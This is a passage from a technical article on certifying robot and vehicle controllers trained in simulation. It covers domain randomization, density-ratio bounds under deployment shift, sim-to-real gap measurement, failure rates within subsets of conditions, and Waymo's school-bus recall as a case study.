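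| Task | Coverage, uniform training | Coverage, GoFlow | Worst tenth, uniform training | Worst tenth, GoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | 1.2% | 27.5% | 0.1 | −2.8 |
| Humanoid | 19.5% | 27.4% | 657 | 377 |
| Ant | 1.4% | 5.6% | 362 | 198 |
| Gear insertion | 0.0% | 3.5% | 8.6 | 14.2 |

GoFlow had the highest average coverage on all six tasks. But on the three walking robots, performance in the worst tenth of conditions was considerably worse than with uniform training, as one would expect if training gives those conditions less weight.

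In the gear task, a robot arm must push a gear onto a shaft without knowing exactly how it is holding the gear. On a real arm, GoFlow succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for uniform training and 3 of 10 without randomization. If GoFlow and uniform training were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between them in GoFlow's favor would occur about 15% of the time.

The policy with 3.5% coverage in simulation succeeds nine times out of ten in reality, probably mostly because the real conditions were easier. The simulated grip was off by up to 5 cm in two directions and also rotated, whereas the researchers shifted the real grip by at most 1 cm in one direction. The two tests also define success slightly differently.

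### A low failure rate by construction

These methods are designed to produce good policies, and spending less training on hopeless conditions serves that purpose. But the tuned distribution becomes a problem if engineers also use it as P and report the violation probability under it.

Suppose a van's conditions fall into two equally large regions of the parameter space. Region A contains ordinary driving and region B contains heavy loads on slippery slopes. On the road, B makes up 5% of conditions. Three policies each fail in 0.1% of A, but they differ in B. The engineers tune the distribution with DORAEMON's rule and α = 99%. Entropy alone would give both regions equal weight, so the algorithm raises B's weight w until the constraint stops it. For a policy that fails in 60% of B, this happens when

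$$0.1\%\,(1-w) + 60\%\,w = 1\%$$

which gives w = 1.5%.

| Failure rate in B | Tuned weight of B | Failure rate under the tuned distribution | Failure rate on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 0.9% | 1% | 5.1% |

The worse a policy performs in B, the less weight its tuned distribution gives B, so all three policies have the same failure rate under their tuned distributions. The engineers set that rate when they chose α. If the requirement were 2%, all three policies would meet it under those distributions, but only the first would meet it on the road.

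Testing on fresh draws from the tuned distribution won't reveal that the distribution avoids the policy's weaknesses. If the engineers freeze the third policy and test it on thousands of new conditions from its tuned distribution, they will correctly find a failure rate of about 1%. The scenario theorem holds for every distribution P, including one tuned in this way.

ADR and GoFlow don't target a fixed success rate, but they shift weight in the same direction. SimOpt and DROPO avoid this bias because they compare trajectories regardless of whether the policy succeeded. Their distributions can still be the wrong choice for P because they may describe only one robot over a short period.

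### Fixing the certification distribution separately

To avoid this bias, engineers should choose the certification distribution P from the operational design domain and field records, and write it down before they see how any candidate policy performs. Every policy is then tested on the same P, so their failure rates are comparable. In the example, P would assign B its 5% probability, and the third policy would fail about 15 of 299 tests.

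Most of the researchers already do something similar when they compare methods. Tiboni et al. and Curtis et al. test on a uniform distribution over the full ranges, whatever distribution the policy was trained on. This removes the bias from tuning. But a uniform distribution still depends on the choice of variable and range, so the failure rates don't predict how often a robot will fail in use.

Sometimes training reveals that no policy can handle part of P. It is tempting to delete that part, but the van would still meet those conditions on the road. The engineers can instead exclude them from the design domain and give the van a way to recognize and avoid them. Suppose the van detects 90% of the conditions in B and safely refuses to drive in them. The second policy then fails in

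$$95\%\times 0.1\% + 0.5\%\times 60\% = 0.395\%$$

of all the conditions that occur, down from 3.1%. This reduction is real because the calculation still counts every condition in B.

A success-tuned distribution can help with this detection. Curtis and colleagues use GoFlow's learned density, together with the policy's expected returns, to decide whether a gear's position is known well enough for the robot to attempt the insertion. If not, the robot moves its camera closer and looks again.

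Engineers should revise P when new records show that icy roads are more common than they thought, or when the hardware changes, as it did with OpenAI's robot hand. But the policy's test results can't be the reason for the revision, and the policy must then be tested again on new samples from the revised P.

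## What happens to the bound when deployment differs from the sampled distribution

Engineers who fix P in advance and test the finished controller on it get a bound on V_P, the violation probability under P. But the vehicle may be deployed where the weather is different, or the traffic may change. Its safety on the road then depends on V_Q, the violation probability under the deployment distribution Q. The test results bound V_Q only if the engineers can also bound how much Q differs from P.

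### Three bounds on V_Q

Let F be the set of conditions in which the controller fails, so that V_P = P(F) and V_Q = Q(F). Moving the vehicle changes how often conditions occur, but not which of them cause a failure. The density ratio r(δ) = dQ/dP is the number of times more likely condition δ is in deployment than in sampling. Multiplying by it turns an average under P into an average under Q:

$$V_Q = \mathbb{E}_P\big[r(\delta)\,\mathbf{1}_F(\delta)\big]$$

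where 1_F is 1 for conditions in F and 0 for all others. If r is never larger than M, replacing it with M gives the ratio bound:

$$V_Q \le M\,V_P$$

Another bound uses the total variation distance d_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set. Since F is one such set,

$$V_Q \le V_P + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends on the average squared ratio, or second moment, instead of the largest ratio:

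$$V_Q \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]\;V_P}$$

| Bound | What the engineers must know | When it is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | A limit on r in every condition | Q includes conditions that P never produces, or M·V_P reaches 100% |
| Total variation | A limit on d_TV | d_TV alone exceeds the requirement |
| Second moment | A limit on the average of r² under P | That average is infinite, or its product with V_P reaches 100% |

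More testing tightens these bounds by different amounts. If it lowers the limit on V_P by a factor of 100, the ratio bound falls by the same factor, but the second-moment bound falls only by a factor of 10. The total-variation bound never falls below d_TV.

When Q includes a few conditions that P never produces, engineers can count all of them as failures and apply the ratio bound to the rest. If hail makes up 0.1% of deployment and the simulator has no hail, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the bound on the failure probability.

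### The same vehicle on icier roads

The vehicle from the first section has a violation probability of 0.409% under P. Its operator moves it to a region with much more ice. We assume that the mix of slopes, speeds and other conditions within each class stays the same, so each class keeps its failure rate.

| Road | Share under P | Share under Q | Ratio | Failure rate | Contribution to V_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
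| Dry | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |
| Wet | 9% | 10% | 1.11 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Icy | 1% | 30% | 30 | 40% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 12.01% |

The ratio bound is 30 × 0.409% = 12.3%, close to the true 12.01%. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares, (30 + 1 + 29)/2 = 30 percentage points, and adding it to 0.409% gives a bound of 30.4%. The average squared ratio is 0.4 + 0.11 + 9 = 9.51, which gives a second-moment bound of 19.7%.

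The ratio bound is so tight because nearly all the failures are on ice, where the ratio is largest. For a vehicle that failed only on dry roads, V_Q would be lower than V_P, but the ratio bound would still be 30 times V_P.

In practice, the engineers would know only an upper limit on V_P. If that limit is 1%, the ratio bound is 30%, the total-variation bound is 31% and the second-moment bound is 30.8%. Lowering the ratio bound to 1% takes 8,986 tests without a failure, and lowering the second-moment bound to 1% takes about 285,000. The total-variation bound can't reach 1% with any number of tests. If the engineers drew directly from Q, they would need 299 tests without a failure to get a 1% bound.

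If the engineers know both P and Q, they can calculate the worst case exactly. They assign the permitted failures to the conditions with the highest ratio first, then to the next highest, until they reach the limit on V_P. With a limit of 2%, the worst vehicle fails on all icy roads, which make up 1% of P, and in wet conditions that make up another 1%. Its V_Q is 30% + 1.1% = 31.1%, whereas the ratio bound is 60%.

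### Low failure rates and long tails

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compared such bounds on 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each measure of distance, they chose the normal distribution P whose largest distance from any of the 25 was smallest. They then calculated how low V_P must be to keep V_Q below 1% when Q is any of the 25.

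With the density ratio, M was 2.05, so a V_P of 0.49% was enough. With the χ² distance, which gives a slightly sharper version of the second-moment bound, V_P had to be at most 0.03%. Total variation gave no usable limit because the distance, 0.24, exceeded the target of 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler and Hellinger distances also failed at this risk level. The density ratio did worse than the others only at risk levels above about 40%, which hardly matter for safety.

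The ratio bound needs P to have tails at least as heavy as those of Q. Suppose a town's daily peak demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and its mean rises from 100 MW in the tests to 105 MW in deployment. The ratio then grows without limit as demand rises, so M is infinite. The average squared ratio is still finite, at 1.28, so a V_P of at most 0.01% gives a V_Q of at most 1.1%. The exact worst-case V_Q is 0.064%.

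Sampling from a wider curve would have avoided the problem. For bell curves with means μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P > σ_Q, Heinlein and colleagues give

$$M = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q}\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2(\sigma_P^2-\sigma_Q^2)}\right)$$

With σ_P = 15 MW, M is 1.66. M limits only dQ/dP, which is all the bound requires. Limiting dP/dQ as well would be far too strict. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that two normal distributions can satisfy both limits only if they are identical.

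The ratio bound also applies to controllers designed from samples. To keep the violation probability below ε under Q, the engineer applies the scenario theorem with ε/M under P. For ten decision variables, a 1% target and M = 10, this raises the number of samples from 2,942 to 29,513. Heinlein and colleagues tested the method on a simulated controller that planned its inputs from 1,000 sampled disturbances. They drew the samples uniformly from a square but confined the real disturbances to its four corners, so M was 4. Over 800 repetitions, the predicted violation probabilities were only slightly higher than the observed ones.

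Engineers can also account for the shift during design with a distributionally robust constraint, which limits the violation probability under every distribution within a stated distance of P.

### The price of broad randomization

Wide parameter ranges make it more likely that P includes the real conditions, but they can also make M very large. Suppose a simulator draws ten parameters independently and uniformly, and deployment occupies half of each range, also uniformly. The deployment conditions fill (1/2)¹⁰ of the sampled volume, so M = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A certified violation probability of 0.1% under P becomes a useless bound of 102.4% under Q. The second-moment bound is also above 100%, and the total variation distance is 99.9%.

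A controller that fails in every deployment condition and works everywhere else has a V_P of 1/1,024, or 0.098%. It would meet the certified limit, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the inequalities.

Certifying a failure probability of at most 1% under Q through the ratio bound takes about 307,000 tests without a failure. On average, about 300 of them fall inside the deployment region, and the other 306,700 provide no evidence about deployment. An engineer who drew every test from the deployment region would need roughly 300 in total.

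The largest ratios of independent parameters multiply, so M grows exponentially with the number of parameters. M would exceed a million if deployment occupied half of each of 20 ranges, but would be only 2.9 if it occupied 90% of each of ten. To keep M below 10 with ten equally shifted parameters, each one's ratio must stay below 1.26.

Dependence between parameters can raise M even when each parameter has the right frequencies. The commuter van from an earlier example met darkness, rain and heavy traffic together five times as often as it would have if the three were independent, so M is at least 5.

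### Re-weighting the tests

When engineers know the ratio r_i for each test, they can re-weight tests drawn from P to estimate V_Q, just as DORAEMON re-weights training episodes to estimate a success rate. Each failure counts r_i times, so a few tests with large weights can dominate the total. The effective sample size, (Σr_i)²/Σr_i², roughly measures how many draws from Q would give an equally precise estimate. For large N, it is about N divided by the average squared ratio. On the icier roads, 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 105.

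If every test passes, the estimate is zero whatever the weights, so the engineers still need an upper bound. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gets one by rejection sampling. The engineers keep each test with probability r/b, where b is an upper limit on r. The tests they keep are independent draws from Q, so the usual calculation applies to them. In the road example, b is 30. The engineers keep every icy test, 3.7% of the wet ones and 2.2% of the dry ones, so they need about 8,970 tests to end up with 299.

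Unlike the ratio bound, this method accounts for where the failures occurred. Suppose another vehicle fails in 1% of dry conditions and nowhere else. Its V_P is 0.9%, so the ratio bound is 27%, but the expected share of failures among the surviving tests is 0.6%, which is the true V_Q.

The weights are usually estimates, so Park and colleagues extend the method to take an interval for each weight and use the worst combination within the intervals. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also proves a guarantee for re-weighted data, but only for bounded weights, and notes that estimated weights require further error control. Large weights also slow convergence. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) uses an argument from Corinna Cortes and colleagues to show that the guarantees improve when the weights have lower variance and a lower maximum.

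Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds a measured quantity instead of a failure rate. Suppose engineers record the stopping distance in 299 tests. If the next drive comes from the same distribution, it has at most a 1 in 300 chance of exceeding the longest recorded distance. If deployment differs from testing, the method weights each recorded distance by how likely its conditions are in deployment relative to testing. It weights the next drive the same way, with its unknown distance set to infinity. The 99% bound is the shortest distance that has at least 99% of the total weight at or below it.

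If the next drive is on ice, it carries 30/(299 + 30), or 9.1%, of the total weight. Because this is more than 1%, no finite distance reaches 99%. A drive on a dry road carries only 0.2%, so weighted conformal prediction gives a finite distance. The 99% is an average over repeated test campaigns, whereas Park and colleagues limit the error with high confidence for the one campaign the engineers ran. In one of their image-recognition experiments, their method stayed within a 10% error limit that weighted conformal prediction exceeded.

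When the weights are unknown, robust conformal prediction uses only a limit on the distance between the two distributions. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, warns that a large shift can make the predicted region infinite.

### Bishop and Povyakalo on mismatched profiles

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with the software that shuts down a reactor. They test it on several kinds of simulated emergencies, called demands, and assume that these kinds occur in the same proportions in the tests as at the plant. At Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand.

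Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived a bound for when the frequencies differ. Let n_i be the number of tests on demands of class i, all passed, and q_i the frequency of that class in operation. With confidence 1−β, the failure probability per demand is at most

$$\max_i\left(\frac{q_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\beta}$$

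The proof considers the worst system that could plausibly have passed the tests. In that system, failures fall first in the class with the fewest tests relative to its frequency in operation, as in the exact calculation for the icier roads. When the test frequencies don't match those in operation, the bound grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio of a class's frequency in operation to its share of the tests, which is again M. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as a loss of "relevant" tests, since only N/S of the N tests still count when the ratio is S.

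In their example, 3,000 tests over five classes give a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence. One class received only six tests. If some class occurs up to ten percentage points more often in operation than in the tests, extra tests that also pass can prevent most of the damage:

| Extra tests | Total tests | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 4.0% |
| 300 on the rare class | 3,300 | 0.22% |
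| 300 on each of the five classes | 4,500 | 0.10% |

The first row comes from an exact numerical solution. The simple formula gives 5.1% because it is too conservative for a class with so few tests.

This remedy requires few tests when there are few classes. If a vehicle passes all 300 tests on each of dry, wet and icy roads, its violation probability is at most 1% at 95% confidence for every mix of the three. But the mix of slopes and speeds within each class must be the same as in testing.

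*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) rescales reliability bounds using how often a program executes each segment of its code. In some cases, the method gives a limit on the failure rate that holds for any change of operational profile.

### New draws from Q, and knowing where failures lie

If simulator runs are cheap, the engineers have little reason to re-weight old ones. Once they have estimated Q from records, they can draw 299 new conditions from the estimate and test the same controller on those. Re-weighting is more useful for expensive tests, such as braking trials on a track.

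The new bound holds for the estimate of Q, so errors in the estimate still matter, but the ratio of true to assumed frequency is usually much smaller than before. If the engineers assume 30% ice and the true share is 35%, a 1% bound becomes at most 1.17%, provided no other class is off by a larger factor. Errors in the frequency of rare classes can weaken the bound more. If flooded roads make up 1% of driving instead of an estimated 0.1%, the bound is multiplied by 10.

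Knowledge of the controller can also lower M. The ratio bound covers the worst case, in which all the failures lie where the ratio is highest. If the engineers can show that the failures all lie in some smaller set of conditions, they can use the largest ratio within that set. If only two of the ten randomized parameters affect whether the vehicle fails, the ratio for those two is 4 instead of 1,024, and the certified 0.1% becomes 0.4%. The engineers need an argument from physics or the controller's design for this, because a few thousand passing runs don't show which parameters matter.

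### Effects missing from the simulator

Everything so far assumes that a condition has the same outcome in the simulator as on the road. A density ratio can correct for how often a condition occurs, but not for an outcome the simulator gets wrong.

A simulator might use one friction coefficient for the whole run. On a flooded road, a tyre can ride up on the water at high speed, so real friction falls as speed rises. No constant coefficient reproduces this, so whatever distribution over friction the engineers choose, the simulator will never produce a vehicle that aquaplanes and then regains its grip as it slows down.

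Attributes that the analyst left out, such as tyre wear, cause the same problem. As the fleet's tyres wear, the listed conditions may stay exactly as frequent as in the tests. The density ratio is then 1 everywhere, but the failure rate has gone up. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for machine-learning classifiers: when the outcomes change but the inputs don't, density ratios "contain no corrective signal". In its experiments, recalibrating with new labelled data after a mild shift restored a precision of 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of inputs that the system answered. After a shift twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered none.

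For a vehicle, the violation probability on the road satisfies

$$V_{\text{road}} \le V_{\text{sim}} + Q\{\text{passes in the simulator, fails on the road}\}$$

where V_sim is the violation probability in the simulator under Q. Simulated tests can bound only the first term. Bounding the second requires real runs, each repeated in the simulator under the same conditions. If none of 100 such pairs passes in the simulator and fails on the road, the second term is at most 3% at 95% confidence.

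But if the vehicle passed all 100 real runs, the engineers could have reported 3% without a simulator. No method that is valid for every simulator can reliably improve on 3%, because the vehicle could fail that often in ways the simulator misses entirely. Pairing is more useful when failures are common, or when each run has a score that the simulator helps predict.

### Measuring the gap with real runs

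Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compared single steps instead of whole runs. They put a robot in a random position, gave it a random command, and measured how far its next state was from the one a simple model predicted. They took the largest of N such gaps as a limit and applied the zero-failure bound to the probability that a new gap exceeds it.

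For small wheeled robots, 600 observations gave a limit that holds for at least 99.5% of draws at 95% confidence, and a further 2,400 observations were consistent with that limit. For a four-legged robot, 100 observations gave a limit that holds for at least 97% of draws. The researchers then added a random disturbance, up to each robot's limit, to every simulated step and looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated runs, again at 95% confidence. On hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 runs and the four-legged robot in all 10.

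The 99% doesn't carry over to the hardware as a guarantee. The gap limit holds for 99.5% of single steps, and a run can have 200 steps. If large gaps occurred independently, 63% of such runs could contain at least one. The researchers also drew the simulated disturbances uniformly and independently, whereas a real robot may drift to the same side at every step. They chose the distribution of positions and commands for the measurements, and a controller in use may favor others. The hardware runs are encouraging, but 40 successes alone only bound the failure probability at 7.2%, and 10 successes at 26%.

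*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) combined a bound on a robot's performance in the simulator with a measured gap between simulator and hardware. Later work lets the gap vary with the robot's state and command. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) does this across the whole state space, but relies on a limit on how quickly the gap can change between states. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) measures the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so its result applies to the real system only if that simulator is accurate.

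For average performance, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the simulator's average with paired runs. Suppose a robot succeeds in 88% of thousands of simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator and 80% in reality. The corrected estimate is 88% − 10% = 78%. In general, with n pairs and N further simulated trials,

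$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(y_i - f_i)$$

where f is a simulated score and y is a real one. Their main method is a more efficient variant that also includes the paired simulations in the first average. The confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, however poor the simulator is, but a poor simulator makes it wide. Pairing helps only if the differences y − f vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary equally, that requires a correlation above 0.5.

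The experiments used a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. With 60 paired trials, the results depended on how well the simulator predicted the real scores:

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose model, three positions | −0.05 | None |

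In the first case, 700 more simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond a certain point, more simulations don't help, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials.

The guarantee assumes that the paired and additional trials come from the same deployment distribution. The experiments didn't fully meet this condition, because they used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchenware, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate online collection. If the additional objects were easier to grasp, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials wouldn't correct it.

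A method by Joseph Vincent and colleagues assumes a size for the gap between simulation and reality, so its result is valid only if the assumed gap is right, as Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. Chen and Weng's method needs neither paired simulated and real trials nor an assumed gap. It uses simulators only to decide how much to bet on each real outcome before seeing it.

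To test whether a robot's success rate could be 50%, for instance, the method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on success at fair odds for that rate. If the rate is 50%, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 rules out 50% at 95% confidence. A cautious bet that multiplies the money by 1.5 after each success reaches 20 after eight successes in a row. If the simulators predict that the robot will nearly always succeed, a bolder bet that multiplies it by 1.95 reaches 20 after five. A misleading simulator leads to losing bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid as long as the real trials are independent draws from the deployment distribution. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials.

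## High failure rates hidden by an average

V_P is an average over all conditions, so a vehicle can meet a limit on V_P while failing very often in some conditions, even if the sampling distribution P matches deployment exactly. For example, the vehicle from the first section fails in 0.409% of all conditions but in 40% of icy ones.

### What a bound on the average says about a subset

The conditional violation probability V_A is the failure rate within a subset A of conditions, such as icy roads. Failures in A can't outnumber failures overall, so P(A)·V_A is at most V_P. If V_P is at most ε, then

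$$V_A \le \frac{\varepsilon}{P(A)}$$

For ice, the true average gives a limit of 0.409%/1% = 40.9%, which is only slightly above the actual 40% because nearly all the failures happen on ice. This limit is the previous section's ratio bound for someone who drives only in A and so meets those conditions 1/P(A) times as often as the tests did.

In practice, the engineers know only that 299 clean tests bound V_P at 1%.

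| Road | Share of conditions | Highest failure rate that a 1% average permits |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1.1% |
| Wet | 9% | 11.1% |
| Icy | 1% | 100% |

For any subset with a probability of 1% or less, this certificate is compatible with a vehicle that fails every time.

### Who bears the difference

Suppose 1,000 people each make 1,000 trips a year in such vehicles, and 1% of the trips are on ice. Together they have about 4,090 failures a year. If the icy trips are spread evenly, each person has about four failures a year. If ten people who live on a frozen mountain pass make all the icy trips, each of them has 400 a year, and everyone else has about one every 11 years.

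Failures can also cluster in time. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each make one trip a day, if the vehicles meet ice independently, about four fail per day, and more than ten fail on only about one day in 300. If instead the whole city freezes over on one day in 100, about 400 vehicles fail on that day and hardly any on the others. The long-run average is still four a day, but a towing service sized for that average can't handle 400. Testing one vehicle at a time gives the same failure rate in both cases, because each run has a 1% chance of ice either way.

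### Testing and training by subset

In stratified testing, engineers draw a fixed number of tests from each subset, keeping P's mix of slopes, speeds and other conditions within that subset. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% on ice at 95% confidence, they need 299 icy tests without a failure. If they drew from all of P, where 1% of conditions are icy, they would need about 29,900 tests on average to get 299 icy ones. Stratifying takes almost no extra effort in a simulator, where engineers can set the road to icy, but on real roads they have to find ice.

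With several subsets, whether β needs correcting depends on the claim. If the vehicle gets approval only after passing 299 tests in *every* subset, 5% is still right. A vehicle that fails more than 1% of the time in some subset would have less than a 5% chance of passing the tests there, whatever happens elsewhere. The problem arises when each subset gets its own certificate, for instance because the operator opens whichever types of road the vehicle passes on. As when engineers choose among several trained policies, each extra subset is then another chance to pass by luck. Dividing β by the number of subsets k keeps the chance of any false certificate below β. The number of clean tests in each subset is then

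$$n \ge \frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Subsets | Tests in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 20 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

The correction itself is cheap, but the total still grows at least in proportion to the number of subsets.

A stricter limit on the average removes the need to name the subsets. If a vehicle passes 29,956 random tests from P, its V_P is at most 0.01%, so its failure rate is at most 1% in every subset with a probability of at least 1%. This includes subsets that nobody has thought of, and β needs no correction. This approach also takes fewer tests than certifying 45 or more subsets separately. But a vehicle that fails only in 0.1% of icy conditions, well within the 1% limit for ice, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 29,956 tests.

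If a subset turns out badly, the engineers can train for it. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the policy whose worst group has the lowest average loss. It resembles maximin, except that it averages within each group, so a single impossible condition doesn't dominate. A common algorithm gives each group g a weight w_g and, after each round of training, updates it according to the group's loss L_g:

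$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Suppose dry, wet and icy roads start with equal weights, the loss is the failure rate, and the step size η is 1. The weight on ice then rises from 33% to 43% after one update, and to 79% after five if the failure rates stay the same. The probability of ice under P doesn't affect these weights.

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to large neural networks in 2019 and found that it wasn't enough by itself. Such networks can fit all their training examples, so every group's training loss is already near zero, and the worst group does badly only on new examples. Worst-group accuracy improved by 10 to 40 percentage points once they also used stronger regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. A policy has less chance to memorize its training conditions in a simulator that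 draws new ones for every episode. The main drawback there is likely to be worse performance in the other groups, and if no policy can handle some group, most of the training may be spent on that group.

### Why testing can't cover every single condition

A driver might want a guarantee for the friction, slope and traffic of the road ahead. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes marginal guarantees, which hold on average over all conditions, from conditional ones, which hold for a given condition. It notes that exact conditional guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

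For a pass-or-fail requirement, we can see why by comparing a vehicle that never fails with one that fails only when the friction coefficient is exactly 0.317. If friction varies continuously, random tests will practically never hit that value, so the two vehicles produce the same test records. A method that is valid for every vehicle at 95% confidence must report a failure rate of 100% at 0.317 for the second vehicle in at least 95% of campaigns. Because the records are the same, it must do so for the first vehicle too. The same argument applies to any other friction value, so the method must report a useless 100% practically everywhere.

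*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the equivalent result for predicted quantities such as stopping distance, where any such method must produce a trivial prediction. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, more data can't improve the precision of such estimates beyond a certain limit.

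Restricting the guarantee to subsets with a probability of at least 1% doesn't help much. If a vehicle's failures have a total probability below 1%, some subset with a probability of exactly 1% contains all of them. Limiting the failure rate to 1% in every such subset is therefore the same as limiting V_P to 0.01%, which requires the 29,956 tests above.

Engineers can do better if they name the subsets in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to get a prediction that holds at the chosen rate within each of a finite family of subsets, even if the subsets overlap. For stopping distances, the method builds the limit from one adjustable amount per subset, such as ice, darkness or heavy loads, and fits these amounts so that the chosen share of distances in each subset stays below the limit. If the subsets don't overlap, this is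 close to calculating a separate limit for each. For example, the longest of 99 icy stopping distances is a 99% limit for the next icy drive.

A limit that holds within each named subset also holds if deployment changes only how common those subsets are, but it isn't guaranteed within a subset that nobody named. The 99% is still an average over repeated test campaigns, as with weighted conformal prediction.

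Physical assumptions, such as stopping distance only growing as friction falls, are another way out.

### Choosing subsets and searching for bad ones

Engineers tend to take the subsets from the operational design domain, because the simulator can already vary its attributes. Other people may care about different subsets. A school district will want to know about stopped buses, and a fire department about junctions near a fire. The choice of subsets would be unimportant if the design domain were divided into cells fine enough that the failure rate was even within each, but hardly anyone can do that.

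Software can also search the test results for subsets with high failure rates. Slice Finder, presented by Yeounoh Chung and colleagues in 2019, starts with single attributes and then combines them, looking for groups in which a model does significantly worse than elsewhere. Finding some subset with a high failure rate is trivial, because the set of all failing conditions has a failure rate of 100%. A useful subset is one that engineers can describe without looking at the outcomes and that might make up a large share of the driving done by some person, in some place or on some day.

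Searching also turns up subsets that look bad only by chance, and retraining the vehicle for those would fix nothing. Suppose the failure rate is 1% everywhere and the engineers run 3,000 tests over 20 attributes with four equally likely classes each. There are 3,040 pairs of classes from different attributes, and they average about two failures each. About 128 pairs will have five or more failures, and the worst will typically have about eight, an apparent failure rate of over 4%.

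The failures are real, and even one is reason enough to look for a cause, but it is uncertain whether the subset has an unusually high failure rate. To check, engineers can draw new tests from that subset. With 300 new tests, a true rate of 1% gives about three failures, while a rate of 4% gives about 12. If they can't run new tests, they can correct for all 3,040 comparisons, but they will then miss more of the subsets that do have high failure rates.

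### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. These stops are a tiny part of driving. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, on 10 December 2025, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo reported that its vehicles would stop or slow for a bus and then drive on too early. The software sometimes concluded that the vehicle was in the bus's way and should move.

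That behavior appeared with a software release that Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September 2025, after changing how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Austin's count is higher than Waymo's 12 partly because it includes later events and covers violations rather than citations linked to one software fault.

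At least one later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so human drivers evidently have trouble with this condition too.

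In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA hasn't yet reached a conclusion. The timing of the incidents is weak evidence that the fix failed to lower the rate, because the faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix, and the inquiry opened nearly a year after it.

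Calculating a conditional violation probability requires the number of violations and the number of stopped buses the vehicles met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator's public filing hides the total number of incidents. Blad's only figure for encounters is a quoted Waymo statement that its vehicles safely handle "thousands" each week. If that meant 2,000, the 12 citations in seven weeks would be slightly under one per 1,000 encounters. But not every violation leads to a citation, and Waymo doesn't say what counts as an encounter, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

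### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

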